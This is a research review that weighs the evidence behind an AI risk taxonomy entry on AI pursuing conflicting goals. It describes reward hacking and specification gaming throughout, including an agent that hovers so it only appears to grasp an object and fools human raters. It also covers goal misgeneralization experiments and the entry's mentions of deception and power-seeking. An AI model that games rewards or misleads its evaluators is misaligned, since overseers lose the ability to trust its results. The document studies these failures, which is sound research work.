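# Evidence on specification gaming and goal misgeneralization behind MIT AI Risk Repository 7.1

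## What entry 7.1 claims and where its support comes from

The AI Risk Repository is a public database of the risks that researchers, companies and governments have attributed to artificial intelligence. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain it. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), an article in the journal *Patterns*, describes how the team copied 1,725 categories of risk from 74 existing frameworks, meaning documents that classify AI risks. The team then sorted these risks both by cause (human or AI, intentional or not, before or after release) and by subject, into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

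Entry 7.1 is the subdomain "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". It covers AI systems that act against ethical standards or the goals of their designers and users. According to the entry, humans may introduce such behaviour while designing and developing a system, "such as through reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation". The system may then use manipulation, deception or awareness of its own situation to seek power, copy itself or reach other goals.

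In two sentences, the entry goes from two fairly specific technical failures to something close to a machine takeover. Researchers have studied both failures experimentally, but how much of the entry their work supports is a separate question, which the repository was not designed to answer.

### The two failures

Both terms developed around reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to get a high score from a reward function. Designers use the reward function to try to express their intended goal as a number. Often the number tracks a proxy, which is something that matches the intended goal in training but can diverge from it.

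Specification gaming means satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. The standard example is a boat in the video game CoastRunners that circled to hit the same targets for points and never finished the race. Reward hacking is specification gaming that exploits a reward or a test score, and it is the usual term when the system is a language model. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on making AI systems act in line with human intentions, also classifies reward hacking as a kind of specification gaming.

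Goal misgeneralization means competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations even though the feedback in training was correct. It happens when the intended goal and a proxy always go together in training, so the feedback doesn't distinguish between them. When later situations differ from those in training (a distribution shift), the system follows the proxy. In the game CoinRun, for instance, agents trained to reach a coin at the end of each level often still ran to the end after researchers moved the coin.

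The word "competently" excludes systems that simply perform badly in a new situation. That is a capability failure, which the repository lists under 7.3 (lack of capability or robustness).

What separates the two main failures is the score that the system gets, at the moment it misbehaves, from the reward it was given:

| Failure | Score on the given reward | Intended outcome | What the system does competently |
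|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming, including reward hacking | High | Not achieved | Exploits the objective as written |
| Goal misgeneralization | High in training, low in the new situation | Achieved in training, not afterwards | Pursues a proxy |
| Capability failure | Low in the new situation | Not achieved | Nothing in particular |

The boat's score was excellent. An agent that runs past the coin earns nothing.

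This works well for games, where anyone can read the reward function and compute the score, but less well when the reward comes from people. Ji and colleagues take the case of a language model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless that occasionally gives a detailed, harmful answer. If the people who rated answers in training would have marked this one down, the model has misgeneralized. If those raters had an incentive to favour answers that seemed more helpful, the harmful answer would have scored well, and the same behaviour counts as reward hacking. Telling the two apart requires finding out what the raters actually rewarded, which the transcript alone doesn't show, and Ji and colleagues concede that the line can be vague.

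### What the 49% measures

About 7% of the risks in the repository fall under 7.1. Slattery and colleagues found at least one of these risks in 35 of the 72 documents that had any risk they could classify, or 49%. Only five of the 24 subdomains appear in more documents. Unfair discrimination appears in the most, at 63%, while risks from many AI systems interacting appear in 7% and the welfare of AI systems in 3%.

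The 49% figure measures how often people who write lists of AI risks include 7.1. Several features of the method keep it from showing more than that, including whether 7.1 is well supported.

The repository's team deliberately set a low bar for what counts as a risk. It adopted a definition of risk as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence, so a framework can contribute an entry without showing that anything has happened. The database also does not record likelihood or severity. An expert who reviewed an early version of the categories suggested trying to capture both, but the team left that for future work. The team started its categories from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, which marked every risk as either observed or anticipated. That taxonomy had no category for AI systems with goals of their own, so the team added one, along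 with the rest of the seventh domain. The finished repository does not mark risks as observed or anticipated, which is the information a reader of 7.1 would most want.

The team wanted broad classifications, so its inclusion rules left out documents that deal with a single category of risk, as well as work that cites or discusses existing classifications without proposing one. The team added the first rule after registering its plan for the review, to keep only the most relevant documents. That rule excludes an experimental paper on goal misgeneralization, however good the experiment is. This is sensible for a project about classification, but it means that experiments on specification gaming or goal misgeneralization normally reach the database only through a framework that cites them.

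Some of the 35 documents cite others in the set, so they are not 35 independent judgements. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites two of the others, the survey by Ji and colleagues and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. An earlier edition of the report, from 2024, counts as a separate document. Some overlap is inevitable in a small field and doesn't show that the frameworks are wrong, but it makes the count a poor substitute for looking at what they rely on.

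The repository also keeps adding frameworks, which could raise or lower the 49% even without new experiments. It had 43 frameworks and about 770 risk categories in August 2024, and its fourth version, in December 2025, added nine frameworks and about 200 categories (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025).

### Six frameworks and what stands behind them

A longer description of 7.1 that accompanies the article lists five technical obstacles: reward hacking, reward tampering (interfering with the process that produces the reward), proxy gaming, goal misgeneralization and goal drift. Slattery and colleagues cite six frameworks together for the whole list, so a reader cannot tell which framework supports which obstacle. Reward hacking and proxy gaming are also nearly the same thing under different names, a kind of confusion the repository was meant to reduce.

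The six are:

- the survey by Ji and colleagues (2023)
- *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors (2023)
- an earlier analysis of existential risk by Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika (2022)
- a study of the ethics of advanced AI assistants by Iason Gabriel and colleagues (2024)
- Thilo Hagendorff's review of the ethics of generative AI (2024)
- Lambert Hogenhout's ethical framework for the United Nations (2021)

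The survey and the 2023 overview show how differently two frameworks can support the same line.

Ji and colleagues come closest to the research. They hold that most alignment failures are either reward hacking or goal misgeneralization. For reward hacking, they cite experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues on badly specified rewards, a mathematical treatment by Joar Skalse and colleagues of when a reward is open to hacking, and a public list of examples that Victoria Krakovna and colleagues began in 2018. They also cite work by Leo Gao and colleagues for the claim that more capable agents exploit a faulty reward more. For goal misgeneralization, their main support is the CoinRun experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, and they also cite work by Rohin Shah and a co-author. These are real studies, but the survey gives each a sentence or two, with no success rates and little on the conditions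 of the experiments.

Ji and colleagues also describe goal misgeneralization inconsistently. In one passage they correctly say that a misgeneralizing agent keeps the capabilities it gained in training. In a later one they write that those capabilities fail to generalize, which would make it a capability failure, and in the next sentence they return to the right definition. This is a small slip in a very long document, but it concerns the distinction that decides whether a case belongs under 7.1 or 7.3.

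*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives three examples from AI under the heading of proxy gaming, whereas the survey offers citations.

The CoastRunners boat is specification gaming by any definition. The second example is software used in American health care to identify patients who needed extra care. It used recent medical costs as one sign of medical need. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, the software identified fewer than half the Black patients it should have. A 2019 study documented this serious harm in a system that was in real use, but it is weaker evidence for 7.1 than it looks, because the designers chose a bad proxy and the software used it as designed. Nothing in the account suggests that the software found a loophole, let alone that it had a goal.

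The third example is social media feeds. Platforms such as YouTube and Facebook select content to keep people watching, and this often favours material that enrages or hooks them. This is closer to specification gaming, and it happens on an enormous scale. Whether it counts as gaming depends on whose goal is the intended one, because a company that earns money from attention may be getting roughly what it wanted even if its users are not.

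The overview's sections on proxy gaming and goal drift do not mention goal misgeneralization. Goal drift is the idea that a system's goals might shift over time, and Hendrycks and colleagues call their section on it "the most speculative". They argue by analogy with people, who may at first want money for what it buys and later want it for its own sake. They think something similar is feasible in AI systems but give no example of it.

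The *International AI Safety Report* cites some of the same works as the survey. Its references include the papers by Pan, Skalse and Langosco and their colleagues, along with a 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization by Shah and colleagues. At least in these documents, support that looks broad rests on a handful of studies. This need not count against 7.1, since a handful of good studies can establish a great deal, but its support depends on how good those studies are.

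### Three steps inside one entry

What they would have to carry is more than one claim. Entry 7.1 joins three:

1. Something goes wrong in training, so that the system exploits its reward or learns a proxy.
2. The system ends up with a goal of its own, which it pursues across different situations.
3. It uses dangerous capabilities, such as deception or manipulation, in the service of that goal.

Evidence for the first step is not necessarily evidence for the second. The boat found a way to score points on one course, but the episode doesn't show whether it had a goal or only a habit that scored points there. A system could also have a stable unwanted goal without the ability or opportunity to do much harm with it.

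The frameworks mostly support the stronger reading. The short text of 7.1 refers to behaviour that humans introduce by accident, but most of the risks filed under it describe AI systems causing harm, often on purpose. When Slattery and colleagues sorted these risks by cause, 74% named the AI system as the source and only 8% a human decision. Just over half presented the harm as the expected result of pursuing a goal, while 14% presented it as unexpected. For 7.3 the pattern reverses, with 72% presenting the harm as unexpected.

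The article and the project's website order the steps differently. In the article, misaligned behaviour "may result in" the use of dangerous capabilities. On the website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, it "may result from" their use, which makes the third step an alternative cause. If the website's wording were right, reward hacking and goal misgeneralization would matter less, because the harm could start without them. The article's wording is preferable because it is later and fits the longer description better.

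That longer description is also explicitly conditional. The worst behaviours follow if researchers cannot solve the technical problems and systems become advanced enough. Hendrycks and colleagues are similarly careful about the third step, and base their case for power-seeking AI on premises they call "plausible but not certain". Part of 7.1 is therefore a forecast. Experiments on present systems can make that forecast more or less believable, but they can't confirm it the way they can confirm that an agent ran past a coin.

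With the steps apart, there are five questions to ask of any body of evidence on the two failures:

1. Does the failure occur? One well-documented case is enough for a yes, as long as it meets the definition. The health-care software shows why that condition matters.
2. How often does it occur? An answer needs a count of all the runs or tasks in which the failure could have happened. A collection of striking examples has no such count.
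3. What causes it? Researchers have to change one thing at a time, such as the reward, the training data or the size of the model, and see whether the failure comes and goes.
4. Does it occur in systems people use? A small agent in a game can prove that a mechanism exists, but commercial systems differ in their training and safeguards.
5. Does it reveal a lasting goal of the kind 7.1 describes? The most telling sign would be the same unwanted aim turning up in situations unlike those of training, and surviving attempts to train it away. Emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, goes further in this direction than a single exploited score. Even so, a system can behave badly in many ways without any one goal behind them.

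## The early catalogue of specification gaming, 2016 to 2022

In 2016, OpenAI was training reinforcement learning agents on video games, including the boat racing game CoastRunners. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that a high score would go with a well-run race and put the game in an internal benchmark.

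OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it arrived just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

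Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a full race takes 60 seconds and earns 250 points, with 10 for each of 20 targets and a bonus of 50 at the end. A lap of the lagoon takes six seconds and hits three targets, for 30 points, so ten laps earn 300 points in the same minute. Raising the bonus to 150 would make the race worth 350, but that only works if the run stops after a minute, because a boat that keeps circling the lagoon has 600 points after two minutes.

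Accounts differ on where the points came from. In *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call them a shaping reward, meaning an extra reward for steps on the way to the real objective. According to OpenAI's first-hand account, they were the game's own score. The difference determines whether the best-known remedy would have worked.

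### Taking the profit out of a loop

Agents that go in circles were already known before 2016. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point, as Klassen (2016) recounts in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

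A year later Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. The designer picks a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every state a number. Moving from state s to state s' then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number that makes later rewards count for less. The agent earns something for climbing to a higher potential and pays it back on the way down.

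In an invented example, three points in the lagoon have potentials of 100, 110 and 120, and γ is 1 to keep the sums easy. The first two legs of the lap each give a reward of 10, and the third, back to the start, gives −20. The total for the lap is 0, whereas the targets gave 30.

With γ below 1, each step's reward shrinks by a further factor of γ, and when one adds up a run of T steps, the middle terms cancel to leave γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. As the run gets longer, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, provided the potential Φ is bounded. Every policy (way of behaving) then receives the same −Φ(s₀), which can't change which policy is best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) adds that single steps around a loop may still give a positive reward, even though looping can't put a policy ahead overall. It also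 notes that in tasks that end, designers need to fix the potential at the end state, usually at zero.

Ng and his co-authors also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other kind of extra reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

But the guarantee covers only the original reward. If the points were an extra on top of a reward for finishing, potential-based shaping would have removed the gain from circling in the lagoon. If they were the game's own score, circling was already better than finishing under the original reward, and shaping would not have changed that. OpenAI's account is the most reliable because OpenAI ran the experiment, and on that account the boat needed a different objective.

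### Krakovna's list

By 2018 several people were collecting stories like this one. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, merged their collections into a master list and invited anyone to add to it through a form. Krakovna's *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018) required that behaviours be "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". The list had about 60 cases by April 2020. *Specification Gaming Examples*, an unofficial copy saved in April 2024, has 74 lines including headings, which suggests around 70 cases. None of the cases described in Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 article involves a language model.

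Some cases come from a badly written reward. Researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Other cases come from bugs in a simulator. One simulated robot was supposed to learn to walk, but it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Cases can also come from people misjudging what the agent did. In one experiment, people's feedback supplied the reward for grasping an object, and the agent learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

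These cases show that specification gaming occurs, but the list is nearly useless for estimating how often. Krakovna and colleagues call these behaviours common, but their 60 cases are ones that people noticed, found striking and sent in. People don't submit agents that behaved as intended, so there is no total from which to calculate a rate. The sources are also uneven, ranging from a research paper for the Lego case to a video by the YouTube programmer Code Bullet for the sliding robot.

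Most of the well-known cases also happened in simulations. One exception, mentioned in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), is a physical circuit designed by an evolutionary algorithm, which picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of producing its own. Krakovna and colleagues argue that even simulator bugs matter for the real world, because the underlying problem is a false assumption by the designer. In their example, someone building a traffic system might assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes. Their argument seems right to me, but the traffic system is hypothetical.

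Every entry also depends on a judgement about what the designer wanted. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol, people admired its creativity because its designers wanted it to win. Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to separate such solutions from cases like the flipped blocks. They also attribute gaming to the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which is a different problem from an AI system having goals of its own.

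### What happens as agents get better

Krakovna and colleagues expected the problem to grow, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this idea with experiments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022).

They wrote nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards for four simulated settings and specified the true reward for each. They trained agents on the proxy alone, then scored them on the true reward. To vary capability, they changed the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting.

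| Setting | Flawed proxies | True reward fell | Fell suddenly at some network size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID response | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

One of the traffic cases is an example of a sudden fall. The researchers wanted short commutes on a highway with an on-ramp, but they rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks let the cars on the ramp merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped those cars from merging at all. The cars on the highway outnumbered those on the ramp and kept their speed, so the average speed rose. The average commute time also rose, because the cars on the ramp were stuck. A developer who had tested only the small networks would have had little warning of this change.

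Network size is a crude measure of capability, so Pan and colleagues also tried longer training, finer control and better observations. These mostly gave the same result. In Riverraid, one proxy looked harmless as networks grew but lowered the true reward with longer training.

In most cases, the proxy had a strong positive correlation with the true reward and hacking still occurred, so it can't be blamed simply on terrible proxies. A bad proxy may partly explain the hacking in the on-ramp case, the only one where the correlation was negative.

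A bigger worry is that these results depend on how the true reward is defined. In the insulin setting, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they defined the true reward as the expected cost to a patient with little money. A patient who can afford the insulin might well prefer the larger network. The COVID case is similar, because the larger network kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early, and failed only on a political cost that the proxy left out.

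The figure of five out of nine has a known total, which the list lacks. But the researchers deliberately built these proxies to be flawed, so the figure does not estimate how often ordinary reward functions go wrong. The experiments are much better evidence about causes. With the proxy held fixed, making the agent more capable was often enough to turn acceptable behaviour into gaming.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

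Pan and colleagues could test only the proxies they thought of. Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe to optimise, regardless of the path training takes.

Write J₁(π) for the expected true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) for its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π' such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π')

In other words, switching from π' to π raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Ties don't count.

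Their example is a cleaning robot in a house where cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1 each. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which are truly worth 2 together. Leaving things out of a reward is sometimes fine, but it isn't obvious in advance when.

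The main theorem is much less encouraging. If the agent can choose among all policies, including those that pick actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only in two uninteresting cases. Either it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

The argument is easiest to see if the agent may toss a weighted coin at the start to decide which policy to follow throughout. The coin chooses between a policy that is best by both rewards and one that is worst by both. Now suppose (again with invented numbers) that a third policy is worth as much as a coin with a 40% chance of choosing the best policy by the true reward, but a 60% chance by the proxy. A coin with a 50% chance is then better than the third policy by the true reward and worse by the proxy, so the pair of rewards is hackable. To avoid this, the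 two percentages have to match for every policy, which means both rewards rank the policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that depend only on the current state, where the coin trick doesn't work. Their proof applies when the environment has finitely many states and actions and the reward depends only on the current step. The result still holds if only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered.

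However, if the agent has only a finite set of policies, such as all those that never act at random, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. This holds as long as at least two of the policies lead to different patterns of behaviour. The result does not give designers a way to find such a proxy.

The main theorem is less worrying than it first appears, because its definition is so strict. It counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if they disagree only about some elaborate behaviour that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they thought in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid hacking in practice. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a looser test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025)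 restates. Under this test, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if maximising it gives a worse true outcome than the reference policy does. This is closer to what people mean when they complain about the boat. The theorem shows that careful design alone can rarely rule out gaming, but experiments are still needed to establish how often gaming happens.

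### The boat as an incident

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, lists the CoastRunners case as *Incident 65*. The record names OpenAI as the developer, the deployer and the harmed party, although OpenAI had called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game. An automatic classifier filed the case under 7.1 and marked it "post-deployment". The "post-deployment" label is wrong because the taxonomy defines deployment as use by end users, not just by developers, and this was a research run.

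Few other incidents share its category. In July 2026 the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, which applies the repository's categories, covered 988 classified incidents. Domain 7 had 261, of which 253 were under 7.3, lack of capability or robustness. The page has no separate figure for 7.1, but at most eight incidents remain for 7.1 and the other three subdomains together. 7.1 therefore has between one and eight incidents, less than 1% of the total.

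The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports in *How is AI harming us?* that its tracker has since grown to 1,600 incidents. The tracker uses a language model to classify voluntarily submitted reports. The team warns of sampling bias and says it has not finished a systematic validation.

The low count is weak evidence that gaming is rare. Loopholes that developers fix during training are seldom reported publicly, and a news story about a failed system may not have enough detail to show whether the system was incompetent or competently pursued the wrong goal. Still, current incident records offer almost no support for 7.1 from systems in real use.

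## The goal misgeneralization experiments and what followed

Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to flaws in the specification, so a good enough specification should prevent it. Goal misgeneralization is harder to dismiss as a design mistake because it can happen even when the reward is correct.

The first experimental demonstrations came from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Under their definition, an agent misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in a new environment, yet its behaviour there looks more like that of an agent with some goal than that of a mindless device. To make this precise, they compare two probabilities for τ, the path the system takes:

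p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R), summed over possible goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d), summed over possible devices d

A device is a rule for choosing actions without pursuing a goal. The first sum, p_agt, is the probability that an agent with each goal on a list would follow the path, weighted by η, the plausibility of that goal beforehand. The second sum, p_dev, is the same calculation for devices. If the reward is low and p_agt > p_dev on average, the agent has misgeneralized.

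Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a gridworld, a small grid of squares, where the possible goals were the squares an agent could reach. One system kept going to the square where the goal had been in training, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. The probability was 0.07 for another system, which had memorised a route and moved at random when it started somewhere else.

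In larger environments, even listing sensible goals is hard, and the paper acknowledges that the computation "quickly becomes intractable". The researchers never did this computation for the video games that made goal misgeneralization well known. Instead, they watched what the agents did and proposed a goal that would explain it.

They also give two conditions they consider necessary for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new situations, since otherwise it memorises sequences of moves. A proxy must also exist that differs from the intended goal in the new situation. Both conditions are easy to meet in practice, but they don't guarantee the failure, which depends on whether the proxy is easier to learn, for instance because it involves simpler features or occurs more often.

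### Coins, cheese, gems and keys

The main experiments used modified games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically.

| Game | In training | In testing | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere within reach | Generally ran past it to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
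| Maze with objects | One yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102) |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The 89% leaves out cases where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. In Keys and Chests, only opening a chest earns a reward, so half the keys in the test were useless. Some agents spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys shown in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

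When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agents did far better at finding moved coins.

It is less clear how completely the other agents ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident, and found that even agents that had never seen a moved coin did somewhat better than that. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment at DeepMind and got nearly identical scores whether the coin was visible or not. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude program that cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The agent's lead of less than four points could come from dodging monsters better. The studies used different baselines,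 so their results don't strictly conflict, but any pull towards the coin was weak. An average score like 59% can also mislead, since an agent can collect most of the coins without looking for them.

Langosco and colleagues then examined the CoinRun agent's policy, which chooses actions, separately from its critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates peaked when the agent was next to the wall at the end of the level, and hardly changed when a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through every time it reached the wall (n = 114). So the policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. This makes it hard to say what goal the whole system had.

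### A stricter definition, applied more widely

Shah and colleagues added a requirement that the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new situation. They count a system as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, would get it to do the task well. A system misgeneralizes if it is capable of the intended task but its behaviour fits some other goal.

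The addition changes how some cases are classified. Langosco and colleagues introduce their idea with an agent that might not recognise the coin in a new place and competently goes to the wrong position. If brief tuning couldn't fix this behaviour, Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure. Their definition is looser in other ways, since it doesn't require reinforcement learning or any representation of a goal inside the system.

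Their best example is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert, avoiding obstacles skilfully but losing points at nearly every sphere, even though it could observe its own rewards. Random movement would have scored much better. This example is more informative than most of the others because nobody built the agent to show goal misgeneralization.

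An agent can also change the situation itself. In another gridworld, agents collected apples, and shields protected them from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step games nearly always had monsters around. When they played 200-step games, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step games didn't have this problem.

In one of two cases involving language models, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples of sums with two unknowns. In each example, the model asked for both values before answering. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when there were no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question, though its instructions were to answer once it had all the values.

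The other is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human ratings, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on what the raters rewarded, as in the case that Ji and colleagues discuss. OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first, and one of InstructGPT's developers guessed that their ratings on harmful questions were noisy. Shah and colleagues therefore list it only as a possible example.

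The sphere-following agent is therefore their one clear case from outside a purpose-built test. They say they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples provide little evidence of how likely it is in practice. They suggest measuring what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training cause misgeneralization when they vary. None of the later work discussed here reports that fraction.

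### Is this just spurious correlation?

Machine-learning researchers have long known that systems learn to rely on features that happen to correlate with the right answer. One skin-lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. A sceptic could say that the agent running to the end of the level is another example of this problem, and that "goal misgeneralization" is only a more alarming name for it.

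Shah and colleagues accept that goal misgeneralization is one kind of robustness failure, but they reply that it requires the behaviour to stay coherent, and that coherent behaviour can do more damage. In the spheres experiment, for example, the agent lost many points by following the anti-expert. When the researchers instead flipped the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck and lost few points.

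The sceptic seems right about the cause, since in both cases the training data fit two rules and the system learned the wrong one. The reply is right about the consequences, at least for systems that take many steps and work around obstacles. The reply is much weaker for a classifier that gives one label per image, and Shah and colleagues blur their own distinction by listing the skin-lesion system as an example, with "detect rulers" as its goal. Asking "What's 6?" is also closer to a bad habit than to a goal in any sense that matters for 7.1.

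### Is "goal" the right word?

Both definitions attribute goals based on behaviour alone. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always somewhere in a five-by-five area at the top right.

Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The agent reached the cheese in roughly 71% of them, so it had not simply learned the wrong goal. Three measures of distance predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, and being close to the cheese made the agent more likely to go for it. They conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context.

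Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels, or grids of internal values, that track where the cheese is. Replacing these values with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the decision point in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Changing a single value out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent to a different part of the maze. This is good evidence that the agent represents a target internally and acts on it, but that target is the cheese, which is the intended goal. They didn't isolate a comparable mechanism for the corner.

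Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze for *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, and their findings make the gem result look less reliable. They noticed that shrinking the image for the agent in the original experiment made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. After they fixed this, most agents still chose a yellow gem over a red line. When they made the line green, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem. These agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the training levels.

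The proposed explanation is that a screen produces yellow by combining red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either colour channel. Against a black background, a red line doesn't show up in the green channel, so an agent relying on that channel goes to the gem because it can't see the line. An apparent preference for colour over shape may therefore be partly an inability to see the line. Under the stricter definition, an agent that can't see the intended object arguably has a capability failure. The explanation is incomplete, since the agents' choices between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in their choices between the red line and the gem.

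More recent work makes a better case for talking about goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach one object, or first one and then another. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. If an agent has consistent preferences, one score per object should predict all its choices. For example, an agent that picks A over B 73% of the time, and B over C equally often, should pick A over C about 88% of the time. Scores like these predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs, even though nothing in training required this consistency.

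The agent also showed traces of the first goal after training on the second. This resembles the persistence that would support 7.1, but the second round of training didn't include the first object, so nothing discouraged the agent from pursuing it. The result shows that an old goal can persist when later training doesn't discourage it, which is easier than persisting through training meant to remove it.

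Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the gem result. They used only one random seed for each training sequence, which is a weakness given how much the seed affected Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results. The large number of related sequences partly makes up for this. "Goal" seems a fair word for what these agents have if it means a fairly consistent tendency to seek some things over others. It would be a mistake to infer that they have a single fixed aim, or one that a second training run would reproduce.

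### Training on the situations that matter

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) found that adding a small share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, as the 2% result in CoinRun suggests, doesn't always prevent misgeneralization. In two of the paper's three gridworlds, ordinary training still produced misgeneralization until about 10% of the levels were of this kind. In the third, 1% was enough.

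They also proved that a small share of training levels that distinguish the two goals may not prevent goal misgeneralization. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and 1% of training levels distinguish the goals. Failing completely on those levels lowers an agent's average reward by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may still produce an agent that fails on them.

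Their alternative relies on regret, the gap between the best achievable reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. An adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, its regret is highest on levels where the cheese has moved, so it trains on more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best reward on any mix of the available levels.

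Actual training methods only approximate this. The strongest version worked even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it used an exact calculation of the best achievable reward, which developers rarely have. When it used an estimate instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests world. The approach also assumes that developers can generate the situations that matter and reward them correctly, and developers who could always do that would have much less of a problem to solve.

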